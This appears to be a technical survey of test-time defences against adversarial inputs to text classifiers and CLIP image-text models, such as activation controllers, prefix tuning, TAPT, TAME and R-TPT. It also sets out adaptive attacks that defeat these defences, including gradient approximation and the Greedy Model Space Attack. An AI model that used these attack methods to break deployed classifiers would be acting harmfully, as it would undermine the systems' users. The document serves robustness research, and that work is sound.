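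The group replaced the slow search with a formula, by assuming that the layers are linear and orthogonal and that the three subspaces are at right angles to each other. The correction then multiplies the residual at layer $t$ by

$$\frac{c}{1 + \lambda_{t+1} + c}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \lambda_t = \frac{c\,(1 + \lambda_{t+1})}{1 + \lambda_{t+1} + c} \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_T = 0 .$$

With $c = 1$, the factor is 0.5 at the last layer, 0.4 at the one before and about 0.38 at the one before that. A smaller factor means a stronger correction, and earlier layers get stronger corrections because all the later layers benefit. The developer can compute these factors in advance, so inference needs no search or backward pass. This is closed-loop control in the strict sense, because a fixed rule computes each correction from the activation.

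The derivation has weaknesses. It replaces the terms for past layers with a constant, so the correction depends only on the current activation. This is in effect proportional control with a different projection. The derivation also assumes that the subspace for activations is at right angles to the subspace for differences, which is false in OPT-1.3B, the largest model tested. At its sixth layer, the two subspaces have 549 and 1,535 dimensions. They would need 2,084 dimensions to be at right angles, but the activations have only 2,048. The predicted error also becomes less accurate in deeper models.

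The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments. The settings chosen on training data give the controller's integral term no weight, and the group suggests that this term accumulates noise from layer to layer. The table shows percentage accuracy on SNLI without and with the controller. A2T and PSO are two more attacks that replace words.

| Attack | DistilBERT | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | OPT-1.3B |
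|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.24 → 86.05 | 90.36 → 89.75 | 92.39 → 92.05 | 91.24 → 88.69 |
| A2T | 53.89 → 62.31 | 74.18 → 75.54 | 59.40 → 64.95 | 49.15 → 63.28 |
| PSO | 49.84 → 54.96 | 66.84 → 67.55 | 52.15 → 56.70 | 48.00 → 60.06 |
| TextBugger | 24.73 → 40.26 | 64.13 → 64.41 | 33.72 → 42.43 | 17.57 → 41.79 |
| TextFooler | 24.69 → 41.73 | 56.37 → 58.27 | 26.43 → 37.29 | 16.64 → 44.70 |

The gains are largest for OPT-1.3B, which also loses the most clean accuracy, and BERT-large hardly benefits. Random guessing can't explain the gains under A2T and PSO, because every baseline there was already well above chance. But the altered texts were designed to fool the models without the controller, so many of them may lie just past the boundary between two labels, where almost any small change to the model would help.

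The group's test on ANLI largely avoids this problem, because people wrote ANLI's examples to fool earlier models, not the classifier under test. The controller raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on ANLI by an average of only 1.08 points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 2.10). The controller may mainly undo attacks tailored to one model. Alternatively, ANLI's examples may be hard without producing unusual activations, which would leave the controller little to correct.

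#### Speed and accuracy of the formula

The formula is much faster than the iterative search. For 10,000 inputs, OPT-1.3B took 123.5 seconds without control, 124.1 with the formula and 757.1 with the search. RoBERTa-large took 36.0 seconds without control, 36.5 with the formula and 263.8 with the search.

How much the formula's assumptions reduce accuracy depends on how strict the subspaces are. The next table compares the formula with the search on RoBERTa-large, using subspaces that keep different shares of the variance in the clean activations. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with the formula, then with the search.

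| Variance kept | Clean | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91.98 / 92.11 | 36.92 / 32.27 |
| 95% | 86.50 / 91.68 | 48.79 / 37.14 |
| 90% | 66.40 / 90.53 | 47.09 / 41.43 |
| 85% | 44.54 / 86.52 | 40.47 / 41.97 |

At 99%, the setting in the main experiments, the formula does slightly better under attack and loses almost no clean accuracy. At 95%, it gains another 12 points under TextFooler but loses more than five points on clean text. With stricter subspaces, the formula greatly reduces clean accuracy, while the search, which doesn't need the formula's assumptions, loses much less.

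No published work seems to compare this controller with prefix tuning on the same model. The paper reports no attack designed against the controller. Such an attack looks straightforward, because the controller only inserts a fixed linear step before each layer, and an attacker can compute gradients through that step as easily as through the rest of the network.

### More recent controllers

Later work drops the assumption that layers are orthogonal. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates each block of a language model by its own linear map, computed around a typical sequence of activations. It then applies the linear quadratic regulator, the standard feedback rule for linear systems with quadratic costs. The paper finds that a block's linear map stays similar across the activations the model can reach, which makes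 the approximation more credible. Its controller steers a chosen feature towards a set value but doesn't try to repair altered inputs. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) argues that several common steering methods are proportional controllers that leave a lasting error.

*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) comes closer to the original purpose. It applies the same regulator to models that are built on video generators and produce actions. The method looks for directions in the activations that represent nuisance features, then adjusts those features at inference without retraining the model. It requires choosing the nuisance features in advance, whereas the methods of Chen and colleagues and of Yang and Liu need only a record of clean activations.

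## Matching means and variances in image-text models

TAPT is a close counterpart of test-time prefix tuning for image-text models. It also tunes a small set of vectors, called prompts, in a frozen model so that the model's activations look more like stored ones. TAPT compares the mean and variance of each layer's activations with stored values, whereas Yang and Liu measure the distance from a subspace. The prompts collapsed when Wang and colleagues never reset them.

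TAPT protects CLIP, a model with two encoders. One turns an image into a vector $f$, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training on more than 400 million image-text pairs taught the encoders to give matching pairs similar vectors. To sort images into $K$ categories, a developer writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and encodes the sentences as $g_1, \dots, g_K$. The probability of category $c$ is then

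$$p_c = \frac{\exp(\cos(f, g_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(f, g_k)/\tau)} .$$

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the categories. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.01 by default, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. If an image has a similarity of 0.27 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog", "cat" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. An attack only has to move $f$ slightly to make "dog" more probable instead.

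A learned prompt in CLIP works much like a prefix. Its vectors join the tokens of the class sentences, the image tokens (small square patches), or both.

### From unusual images to attacked ones

Researchers first tuned prompts at inference to help CLIP with unusual images, such as sketches, rather than to defend it against adversarial inputs. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (*TPT*, 2022) tunes a text prompt for a single test image. It makes many random variants of the image, called views, and keeps those that CLIP classifies most confidently. It then adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy, or uncertainty, of CLIP's average prediction across those views.

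Low entropy means that the model is confident, but it can still be wrong. In *Align Your Prompts* (2023), Hassan, Gani and colleagues added a second term that compares the views' activations with stored means and variances. They called the method PromptAlign. CLIP's training data isn't public, so they recorded the statistics on ImageNet. They also had to put prompts in the image encoder, because the text encoder processes the same class names whatever the image is, and its activations contain no sign that an image is unusual. On four datasets of unusual images, PromptAlign was on average 3.08 points more accurate than the same prompts without tuning at inference.

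TAPT applies the same matching term to attacked images. The main changes are that it starts from prompts trained to resist attacks and uses two sets of stored statistics instead of one.

### How TAPT tunes its prompts

The developer first trains two sets of prompts on ImageNet, one with adversarial training and one with ordinary training. With each set in place, the developer runs ImageNet through the image encoder and stores the mean and variance of the activations at every layer. At inference, TAPT starts from the adversarially trained prompts and processes each image as follows:

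1. Make 63 random crops, some of them mirrored, and add the original to get 64 views.
2. Classify all the views and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy, which is about six.
3. Compute the loss below on those views and take one gradient step on the prompts.
4. Classify the image with the new prompts, then reset them.

Let $h_l(v)$ be the activation of view $v$ at layer $l$, and let $n$ be the number of views kept. Their mean and variance, computed separately for each coordinate, are

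$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{v} h_l(v), \qquad \sigma_l^2 = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{v} \left( h_l(v) - \mu_l \right)^2 .$$

The distance from the statistics recorded with the adversarially trained prompts is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( \lVert \mu_l - \mu_{\text{adv},l} \rVert_1 + \lVert \sigma_l^2 - \sigma_{\text{adv},l}^2 \rVert_1 \right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all coordinates. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the same distance from the statistics recorded with the ordinary prompts. With $\tilde{p}_c$ for the average probability of category $c$ over the views, the full loss is

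$$\mathcal{L} = - \sum_{c=1}^{K} \tilde{p}_c \log \tilde{p}_c + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} .$$

The views, which all come from the same image, take the place of a batch.

TAPT takes its single step with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so if the optimiser starts afresh for each image, every number in the prompts changes by only about the learning rate, 0.0005. The loss therefore affects little more than whether each number goes up or down. When the entropy term and the matching terms have gradients of opposite sign for a number, the larger gradient determines the direction.

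### What alpha does

The labels "adv" and "clean" refer to the prompts in place when the statistics were recorded, and both sets of statistics describe ImageNet. With $\alpha = 1$, tuning pulls the activations towards those of a network prepared for attacks, which may reduce clean accuracy, while $\alpha = 0$ pulls them towards those of an ordinary network, which may reduce robustness. Wang and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$.

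Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ is not quite a halfway point, because the loss uses absolute differences. Take one coordinate whose stored mean is 1 with the ordinary prompts and 3 with the adversarially trained ones. If the views have a mean of 5, both terms pull it down, with a combined strength of $\alpha + (1 - \alpha) = 1$ whatever $\alpha$ is. If their mean is 2, the terms pull in opposite directions, leaving a net pull of $2\alpha - 1$ towards 3, which is zero at $\alpha = 0.5$.

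At $\alpha = 0.5$, any value between the two stored ones is equally good, and only values outside that range need correcting. The best value is the adversarial one for any larger $\alpha$ and the clean one for any smaller $\alpha$. With a squared loss, the best value would move gradually from 1 to 3 as $\alpha$ rose. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 seems sensible if both networks are good models of normal behaviour, but the main ablations in the paper don't vary it.

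### Comparison with the subspace distance

The two kinds of matching detect different problems. In the earlier two-dimensional example, clean activations lie along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. If their positions on that line have mean 0 and variance 1, the stored means are both 0 and the stored variances are 0.64 and 0.36.

Suppose an attack moves the activations to the mirror-image line, along $(0.8, -0.6)$, with the same spread. Mean-and-variance matching doesn't detect the change, because each coordinate has the same mean and variance as before. The subspace distance detects it, because 96% of each activation's length now lies outside the reference subspace. If another attack pushes every activation far along the original line, to around $(8, 6)$, the subspace distance is zero, but the coordinate means are off by 8 and 6.

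Means and variances thus miss changes in how coordinates vary together, and the subspace distance misses changes in how far activations lie along the usual directions. The Wasserstein distance, which measures the cost of moving one distribution onto another, covers both. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, write its square as

$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left( \Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2 \left( \Sigma_1^{1/2} \Sigma_2 \Sigma_1^{1/2} \right)^{1/2} \right),$$

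where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the full covariance matrices. The formula is exact for Gaussian distributions and gives a lower bound for others. For the two mirrored lines, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.44. Zhu and colleagues apply this distance to image views and class sentences, however, and don't compare activations with stored ones.

Matching means and variances requires much less storage than Yang and Liu's projection matrices. CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder has 12 layers with activations of length 768. TAPT stores one mean vector and one variance vector per layer for each of its two references, or 36,864 numbers in total. Yang and Liu's matrices for three layers of GPT-2 medium contain about 3.1 million numbers, although storing only the $p$ main directions would reduce that. TAPT also uses the same statistics for every task, whereas the text defence needs correctly classified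 training examples for each one.

Using one reference for everything has a drawback. The six or so views show a single object, so their activations should vary much less than those of all ImageNet images and should centre on a different point. An image that matched the stored statistics perfectly would resemble an average over ImageNet's 1,000 categories and would be hard to identify. The subspace distance is safer because it does not penalise differences within the subspace. TAPT probably avoids the problem because it takes only one small step.

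### R-TPT: voting without matching

*R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) defends CLIP without stored statistics. It tunes only the text prompt, which changes the vectors of the class sentences but can't change the image's activations. It relies on cropped or distorted views of the image to counteract the attack. An attacker chooses each pixel change for its exact place, so cropping or distorting the image often spoils the effect.

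R-TPT first changes the entropy term. The entropy of an average prediction $\bar{p}$ over $n$ views splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{v} \left( H(p^v) + \mathrm{KL}(p^v \,\Vert\, \bar{p}) \right).$$

$H(p^v)$ measures how uncertain the model is about view $v$, and the KL divergence measures how far its prediction for that view lies from the average. For example, if one view is 90% "cat" and another is 90% "dog", the total is 0.69, of which 0.33 is uncertainty and 0.37 is disagreement (the parts are rounded). Lowering the total also pushes the predictions for different views closer together. This can do harm under attack, because the model is often confidently wrong about the attacked original, which then passes the confidence filter and pulls the average towards the wrong label. Sheng and colleagues drop the KL part and minimise only the uncertainty, while TAPT keeps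 both parts.

After one step of tuning, R-TPT combines the predictions for all 64 views in a weighted vote. A view's weight depends on how similar its image vector is to those of its nearest neighbours among the other views. The attacked original tends to be an outlier, so its weight is close to zero.

### TAME: a mixture of five prompts

The group behind TAPT published a successor in May 2026. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, argue that a single prompt is too limited to correct every kind of distortion, and replace it with five. A small network called a router looks at the image and gives each prompt $P^e$ a weight $\pi_e(x)$. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses the mixture

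$$\tilde{P}(x) = \sum_{e=1}^{5} \pi_e(x)\, P^e .$$

The loss has the same entropy and matching terms as before, again with $\alpha = 0.5$. Two extra terms stop the router from always choosing the same prompt and the prompts from becoming copies of each other. TAME updates the five prompts and the router together in a single step, then resets them before the next image. It uses 256 views, whereas TAPT uses 64.

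The mixture doesn't add robustness by itself. Without tuning at inference, the five prompts score 10.8% under AutoAttack on average, while a single adversarially trained prompt of the same design scores 17.2%.

### Results on eleven datasets

Wang and colleagues compared the three defences on ImageNet and ten other datasets, which cover subjects such as pets, food, textures and satellite images. The table gives average percentage accuracy with ViT-B/16 when the attack can change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. CW and DI are two other gradient-based attacks.

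| Attack | Undefended | R-TPT | TAPT | TAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | 4.5 | 48.9 | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| CW | 0.1 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| DI | 7.1 | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.9 |
| AutoAttack | 0.1 | 51.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |

All three recover most of what the attacks destroy, and they end up close together. Under AutoAttack, the two methods with matching are 2.4 and 2.7 points ahead of R-TPT, which has none. Under PGD-100, R-TPT is slightly ahead of TAPT. (All three also do better under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack on the undefended model. This suggests that the attacks did not target the defences themselves.)

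TAME's lead over TAPT under AutoAttack comes entirely from ImageNet, where it scores 60.8% and TAPT 55.1%. On the other ten datasets, TAME averages 53.4% and TAPT about 53.7%. ImageNet is the source of both the starting prompts and the stored statistics, so the mixture seems to help most where the defence already has the most information. On satellite images, TAPT scores 44.4%, TAME 36.8% and R-TPT 30.2%. TAPT's lead there is surprising, because satellite images look little like the photographs used for its reference statistics.

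Larger pixel changes are much harder to undo. Under PGD, TAME's average accuracy falls from 51.6% at 1/255 to 40.6% at 2/255 and 18.3% at 4/255. Taking four tuning steps instead of one raises these figures to 53.1%, 45.1% and 28.8%, so there is no sign that a few extra steps make the images too average to recognise.

### How much matching contributes

The defences differ in too many ways for a gap of two or three points to show that matching adds very little. R-TPT starts from a handwritten prompt and includes a vote. TAPT and TAME start from prompts adversarially trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs, and their published algorithms don't include a vote.

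An ablation of TAME on ImageNet is more informative. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, keeping the two router terms throughout.

| Terms in the loss | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No tuning at inference | 25.31 |
| Entropy only | 30.46 |
| Matching only | 57.63 |
| Entropy and matching | 61.70 |

The last figure agrees with TAME's score under PGD-100 at 1/255. Matching raises accuracy by 32 points alone and by 31 when added to entropy. Entropy adds only five points alone and four when added to matching. Matching therefore accounts for most of TAME's gain, at least on the dataset that supplied the statistics. The paper doesn't repeat the test on the other ten datasets, where the reference statistics fit less well.

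The requirements look very different in Sheng and colleagues' ablation. They used a ResNet50 image encoder and PGD at 1/255, and averaged the results over ImageNet and four of its variants.

| Parts in use | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 0.3 |
| Entropy | 47.2 | 0.7 |
| Plain average of the views | 42.7 | 29.5 |
| Plain average and entropy | 46.7 | 34.2 |
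| Weighted vote | 44.8 | 33.4 |
| Weighted vote and entropy | 47.1 | 35.4 |

Tuning the prompt by entropy alone barely helps against the attack. Averaging the predictions for the views without tuning gives 29.5%, and weighting them adds about four points. Tuning then adds two points under attack and a similar amount on clean images.

The ablations suggest that matching and voting achieve roughly the same accuracy under attack. With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet under PGD-100, matching alone reaches 57.63%, and R-TPT, which has no matching, reaches 54.8%. One explanation, as with the altered texts, is that many attacked images lie just past the boundary between two labels, so a crop or a slight change to the prompts can restore the correct label. If so, matching is effective, but other corrections can work about as well.

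Two missing experiments would help to test this. The first is a control that changes the prompts by the same amount in a random direction, or towards the statistics of an unrelated dataset. If that also raised accuracy by 30 points, the stored statistics would matter less than they appear to. The second is a test of TAME with R-TPT's vote added. If the two methods correct errors on different images, the combination should do clearly better than either alone.

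Wang and colleagues also varied which layers they matched. Matching only layers 2 to 4 gave 61.71% on ImageNet, matching all the layers gave 61.09%, and matching the last few gave 59.29%. This agrees with Yang and Liu's choice of the lowest layers for text, though the effect is small, since even the worst choice of layers keeps nearly all of the benefit.

### Newer methods and outside comparisons

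Most methods that followed R-TPT try to make better use of the views, without matching against stored activations. *SS-TPT* (2026) scores the quality of each view and uses the scores in both the tuning and the final vote, so it needs fewer views. Hai, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness*, point out that random changes can destroy the detail that distinguishes similar categories, such as two dog breeds. They use the image encoder's attention to find the important regions and alter those less than the rest. In the vote, they give less weight to views on which the encoder's attention is scattered.

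Zhu and colleagues' method, RITA, treats the views as a distribution and gives each category several text prompts instead of one. It picks the category whose prompts are closest to the views under a version of the Wasserstein distance. It also stores confident views from earlier images, so one image can affect later ones, even though Zhu and colleagues describe their tests as treating every image independently.

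Their experiments include an independent test of R-TPT and a baseline that simply averages the views. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over eight datasets, with ViT-B/16 at 1/255.

| Attack | Plain average | R-TPT | RITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.6 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
| CW | 53.1 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| DI | 45.7 | 44.2 | 46.2 |

The plain average beats R-TPT under all three attacks and is within about a point of RITA. In Sheng and colleagues' tests with the same encoder, under PGD at 4/255, R-TPT averaged 43.7% over seven datasets, well ahead of the plain average's 35.2%. (These averages leave out an eighth dataset, of aircraft, because the paper prints the same figures for its clean and robust accuracy.) The stronger attack may explain part of the difference, since it leaves more of the views misleading and so makes weighting them matter more. Zhu and colleagues' plain average also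 probably uses better views or class descriptions, since its clean accuracy is 61.1%, against 58.4% for Sheng and colleagues' on the same eight datasets.

Results for R-TPT vary even more in other comparisons. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), it is 0.7 points behind the paper's own defence on ImageNet but 28 points ahead on CIFAR-10. *ATAC* (2025) reports beating earlier defences such as R-TPT by nearly 50 points on average under PGD. A lead that large would require almost perfect accuracy if R-TPT scored about 50%, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so the conditions in *ATAC* must have been much harder for R-TPT.

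TAPT has had less outside scrutiny. Zhu and colleagues discuss it without testing it. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu (2026) surveys defences and lists TAPT and R-TPT as the two examples of test-time adaptation, but includes neither in the experimental comparison. The only direct comparison of matching with voting seems to come from the group that developed TAPT and TAME.

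## Attacks designed against the defence

Most of the robust accuracies so far seem to come from transfer attacks. An adaptive attack instead searches for inputs that fool the model while the defence is running. If $\psi(x')$ is the added prefix that tuning produces for an altered input $x'$, and $N(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to $x$, the adaptive attack looks for

$$\max_{x' \in N(x)} \; \mathcal{L}\left(y, f(x'; \psi(x'))\right).$$

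A transfer attack solves the same problem without the added prefix. Any search gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better search might find more errors. An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the search was poor, and it is hard to tell which when the defence runs its own optimisation.

### Why the search is difficult

Strong attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss. For a model that tunes itself, the chain rule gives two terms:

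$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dx} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi}\,\frac{d\psi}{dx}.$$

The first term treats the added prefix as fixed. The second accounts for the fact that a different input leads to a different prefix. If tuning takes plain gradient steps of size $\eta$ on a matching loss $M$, the derivative in the second term obeys

$$\frac{d\psi_{k+1}}{dx} = \left(I - \eta \frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial \psi^2}\right) \frac{d\psi_k}{dx} - \eta \frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial \psi\, \partial x}.$$

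Every tuning step multiplies the earlier result by another matrix, and over many steps the product can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. In the earlier two-dimensional example, each step multiplied the residual by 0.36, so if the attacker lengthens the initial residual slightly, only 0.6% of that change remains after five steps. The tiny gradient is accurate in that case, because tuning removes nearly all of the attacker's change. In a deep network, gradients can also vanish for numerical reasons, and then the attacker's search stalls even though a successful change exists.

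Some defences also include operations without a useful derivative, such as discarding all but the most confident views of an image. Others crop images at random, so the attacker gets a different gradient each time for the same image. Each trial is also slow. Croce, Gowal and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, measured nine test-time defences and found that a prediction took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the model alone. Closed-loop control took 59 times as long, so a 100-step attack on it takes as long per image as about 5,900 ordinary predictions.

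### Standard remedies

Evaluators have several ways round these obstacles.

- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defence as usual in the forward direction, but replaces it with something simpler when computing the gradient. Often the replacement is the identity function, as if the defence had done nothing. The gradient is then wrong in detail but can still point in a useful direction.
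- Expectation over transformation (EoT) deals with randomness by computing the gradient several times and averaging. Croce and colleagues averaged between 4 and 200 runs, depending on the defence.
- Label-only attacks need no gradients or probabilities. They submit many versions of an input and observe only the predicted label, so vanishing gradients don't affect them.
- A transfer attack can also be made stronger by choosing inputs on which the undefended model is confidently wrong, instead of inputs that have barely crossed the boundary between two labels.

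The last remedy matters because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image if the model already misclassified it or if no attack succeeded. Once it has caused an error, it also doesn't make that error more confident. Against a robust model, most of its output is therefore unaltered images. Croce and colleagues demonstrated the effect on SODEF, a defence that passes a network's activations through a differential equation. The underlying network scored 53.9% under AutoAttack. The defended version scored 60.9% on the images transferred from that attack, an apparent gain of seven points. On high-loss images transferred from APGD, a variant of PGD, it scored 52.2%, slightly worse than the network alone.

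### Nine defences under direct attack

That study tested SODEF, closed-loop control and seven defences that alter the input before classification. It used CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 8/255 for every defence except closed-loop control. All nine defences were less accurate than their developers had reported, and four had less than half their reported accuracy.

Five of the defences were applied to networks that training had already made robust. One made no difference to robust accuracy, and the other four lowered it by between 1 and 5.5 points. The remaining four defences were applied to networks whose own accuracy under attack was at most 7.7%. Three of these added about four to six points. The fourth raised accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but adversarially trained networks in the same study scored well above that with no optimisation at inference.

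The most effective attack differed from one defence to the next, so no standard benchmark would have found all of these weaknesses. Croce and colleagues advise running several kinds of attack and checking that the adaptive one does more damage than the non-adaptive one, because an adaptive attack that does less is probably badly built. They still regard adaptation at inference as promising, partly because a defence that requires extra computation from the defender might require even more from the attacker.

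### The closed-loop controller

Of the nine defences, closed-loop control is the most similar to prefix tuning. It adds a correction to the activations at each layer. Chen, Li and Zhang had reported 50% accuracy for it at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 11% at 8/255. Croce and colleagues tested it at 2/255, where it had looked strongest.

They had to rebuild the defence first, because no trained models were public and some settings were undocumented. They trained a 20-layer image network, fitted linear subspaces to its activations with the published code, and searched for settings that came close to the original results. Their version scored 89.1% on clean images. When a 20-step PGD attack targeted the network without the controller, the defended network scored 34.5% and the network alone scored 0%. The rebuilt defence was weaker than the original but still showed a large apparent gain.

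Chen, Li and Zhang had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to steer the corrections towards zero, and because computing gradients through the controller's optimisation would be too difficult.

The first reason is flawed because an attacker can defeat the controller without switching it off. The attacker only needs the network to give a wrong label, which it can do even while the corrections are large. In the earlier two-dimensional example, tuning removed the residual completely, but the label could still be wrong.

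The second reason fails because the attacker needs only an approximate gradient. Once the controller has finished its iterations, the attacker can treat its corrections as constants added to the activations. The model is then an ordinary network, and backpropagation gives the first term of the chain rule above. The attacker changes the image slightly, lets the controller compute new corrections, and repeats.

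| Attack at 2/255 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 20-step PGD, ignoring the controller | 34.5 |
| 20-step PGD, holding the corrections fixed in the gradient | 9.5 |
| APGD with the same gradient | 5.6 |

The first two attacks have the same number of steps and the same limit on pixel changes. Taking the controller into account alone removed 25 of the 34.5 points. Even 5.6% may be too high, since the attack still ignores the second term of the gradient. The result also agrees with the tiny gains Chen, Li and Zhang later measured against an attacker who knew about the controller.

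### Defences that learn from the test batch

When a batch contains more than one input, an attacker faces a further problem because the altered inputs help determine the model they have to fool. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) analyse this as a game in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. The attacker alters a batch of test inputs, the defender adapts the model to the altered batch, and a referee measures the adapted model's accuracy on that batch. The attacker knows the defender's procedure but not the random numbers the defender draws after the attack.

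A simple strategy is to attack the current model, let the defence adapt to the resulting inputs, attack the adapted model, and repeat. This tends to cycle, because each new batch of inputs fools the previous model, but the defence then adapts to that batch and produces a different model.

The Greedy Model Space Attack avoids this by attacking all the models seen so far at once. Let $F_0$ be the original model and let $\Gamma$ be the defence's adaptation procedure. In round $i$, the attacker computes

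$$U_i = \arg\max_{U'} \; \frac{1}{i+1} \sum_{j=0}^{i} \mathcal{L}(F_j, U'), \qquad F_{i+1} = \Gamma(U_i),$$

and at the end keeps the batch that did the most damage to the model adapted to it. (A second version maximises the smallest of the losses instead of their average.) A batch that fools many versions of the model will probably fool the next one too.

Chen, Wu and colleagues tried the attack on DENT, which adapts an image classifier by adjusting the scale and shift parameters in its normalisation layers. For each batch, DENT starts from the original parameters and takes six steps to make the predictions more confident while keeping them spread over the classes. Its developers had reported gains of more than 20 points under AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, averaged over seven adversarially trained networks.

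| Defence | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | AutoAttack | 51.1 |
| DENT | AutoAttack, run on the adapting model | 74.4 |
| DENT | AutoAttack, transferred from the original network | 57.0 |
| DENT | PGD for confident errors, transferred | 52.5 |
| DENT | Greedy Model Space Attack | 52.5 |
| DENT | Greedy Model Space Attack, attacker chooses the order | 46.4 |

DENT's gain shrinks from 23 points to about 1.5. Transferred PGD reduced the gain as much as the more elaborate attack did, seemingly because this version of PGD searched for confident errors. DENT makes predictions more confident, so it can easily correct a low-confidence error but tends to reinforce a high-confidence one.

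In the last row, the attacker collects up to 256 altered images, sorts them by label and submits them in that order. Each batch then contains only a few classes, while DENT is designed to spread its predictions over all classes. Accuracy ends up almost five points lower than without a defence.

The Greedy Model Space Attack made a much larger difference against a defence that trains a new network for each test set, using the labelled training images and the unlabelled, altered test images. On CIFAR-10, this defence scored 60.5% under transferred PGD and 54.0% under the simple back-and-forth strategy, but only 5.5% under the greedy attack. A defence can do well against transfer attacks, and even against a simple adaptive attack, and still have almost no robustness.

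One defence held up. It trains a new network adversarially for every batch, with fresh random numbers, and it scored 54.1% under the strongest attack tested, compared with 45.3% for a single adversarially trained network under AutoAttack. The attacker prepared the images against ten networks trained in the same way, but the images didn't transfer well to an eleventh. However, repeating adversarial training for every batch is far too slow for most uses.

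### Attacking a tuned prefix

Yang and Liu's defence is easier to attack than most of these in one respect. If the added prefix always starts from the same values, the tuning involves no randomness, so an attacker who has the base prefix and the stored matrices could compute the exact prefix for any single input before submitting it.

Some of the text attacks don't need gradients either. PWWS needs only output probabilities, so an evaluator could run it unchanged with the defended classifier answering each query. The only obstacle is time, since every query would require five or ten tuning steps. The experiment would show whether the scores near 50% on film reviews arise only because the texts were chosen to fool a different classifier.

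Universal triggers do rely on gradients, so the shortcut from the closed-loop case applies directly. An evaluator could hold the added prefix fixed while computing the gradient, substitute new words into the trigger, retune the prefix and repeat. A trigger has to work in many batches, each with its own prefix, so the evaluator would do best to search for words that succeed against several tuned prefixes at once, as in the greedy attack.

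The prefix might not fail as badly as the controller. Someone attacking an image can make tiny changes to thousands of pixel values, while someone writing a three-word trigger can only choose three words from a vocabulary. Some of the 85.72% accuracy against triggers on SST-2 might well survive an adaptive attack, but how much is unknown because there seems to be no published adaptive evaluation of the method.

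The papers that introduced the image-text defences TAPT, TAME and R-TPT describe no adaptive attack in their main experiments. All three defences normally take a single tuning step, so an evaluator would have few steps to differentiate through and would mainly have to average over the random views. *ATAC*, which corrects CLIP's image vectors directly, is an exception among defences for CLIP. It reports adaptive attacks and describes its robustness under them as nontrivial and better than that of other test-time defences.

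### When stronger attacks do less damage

TAPT, TAME and R-TPT all did better under AutoAttack than under PGD in the earlier comparison, although AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack. It succeeds if any of its four component attacks does, so running it directly on a classifier should do at least about as much damage as PGD. Wang and colleagues tested several other methods in the same experiment, using ViT-B/16 at 1/255 and averaging the results over eleven datasets.

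| Method | Tuning at inference | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | No | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| One adversarially trained prompt | No | 22.7 | 17.2 |
| TAME's five prompts | No | 25.7 | 10.8 |
| R-TPT | Yes | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| TAPT | Yes | 48.1 | 53.8 |
| TAME | Yes | 51.6 | 54.1 |

AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against every method that stays fixed, but weaker against every method that tunes at inference. The most likely explanation is that the images for the last three rows came from an attack on a model without the tuning. DENT shows the same reversal under transfer attacks, with 52.5% accuracy against PGD and 57.0% against AutoAttack.

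AutoAttack stops early, which would produce this result in two ways. First, its altered images lie just past the decision boundary and are easy to repair, while PGD keeps increasing the loss for all 100 steps. Second, AutoAttack does not alter images that the model already misclassifies. In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, CLIP with the same encoder misclassifies 38.6% of clean images. If a defence classified 15% of those images correctly when unaltered and none of them after PGD, that alone would account for almost six percentage points.

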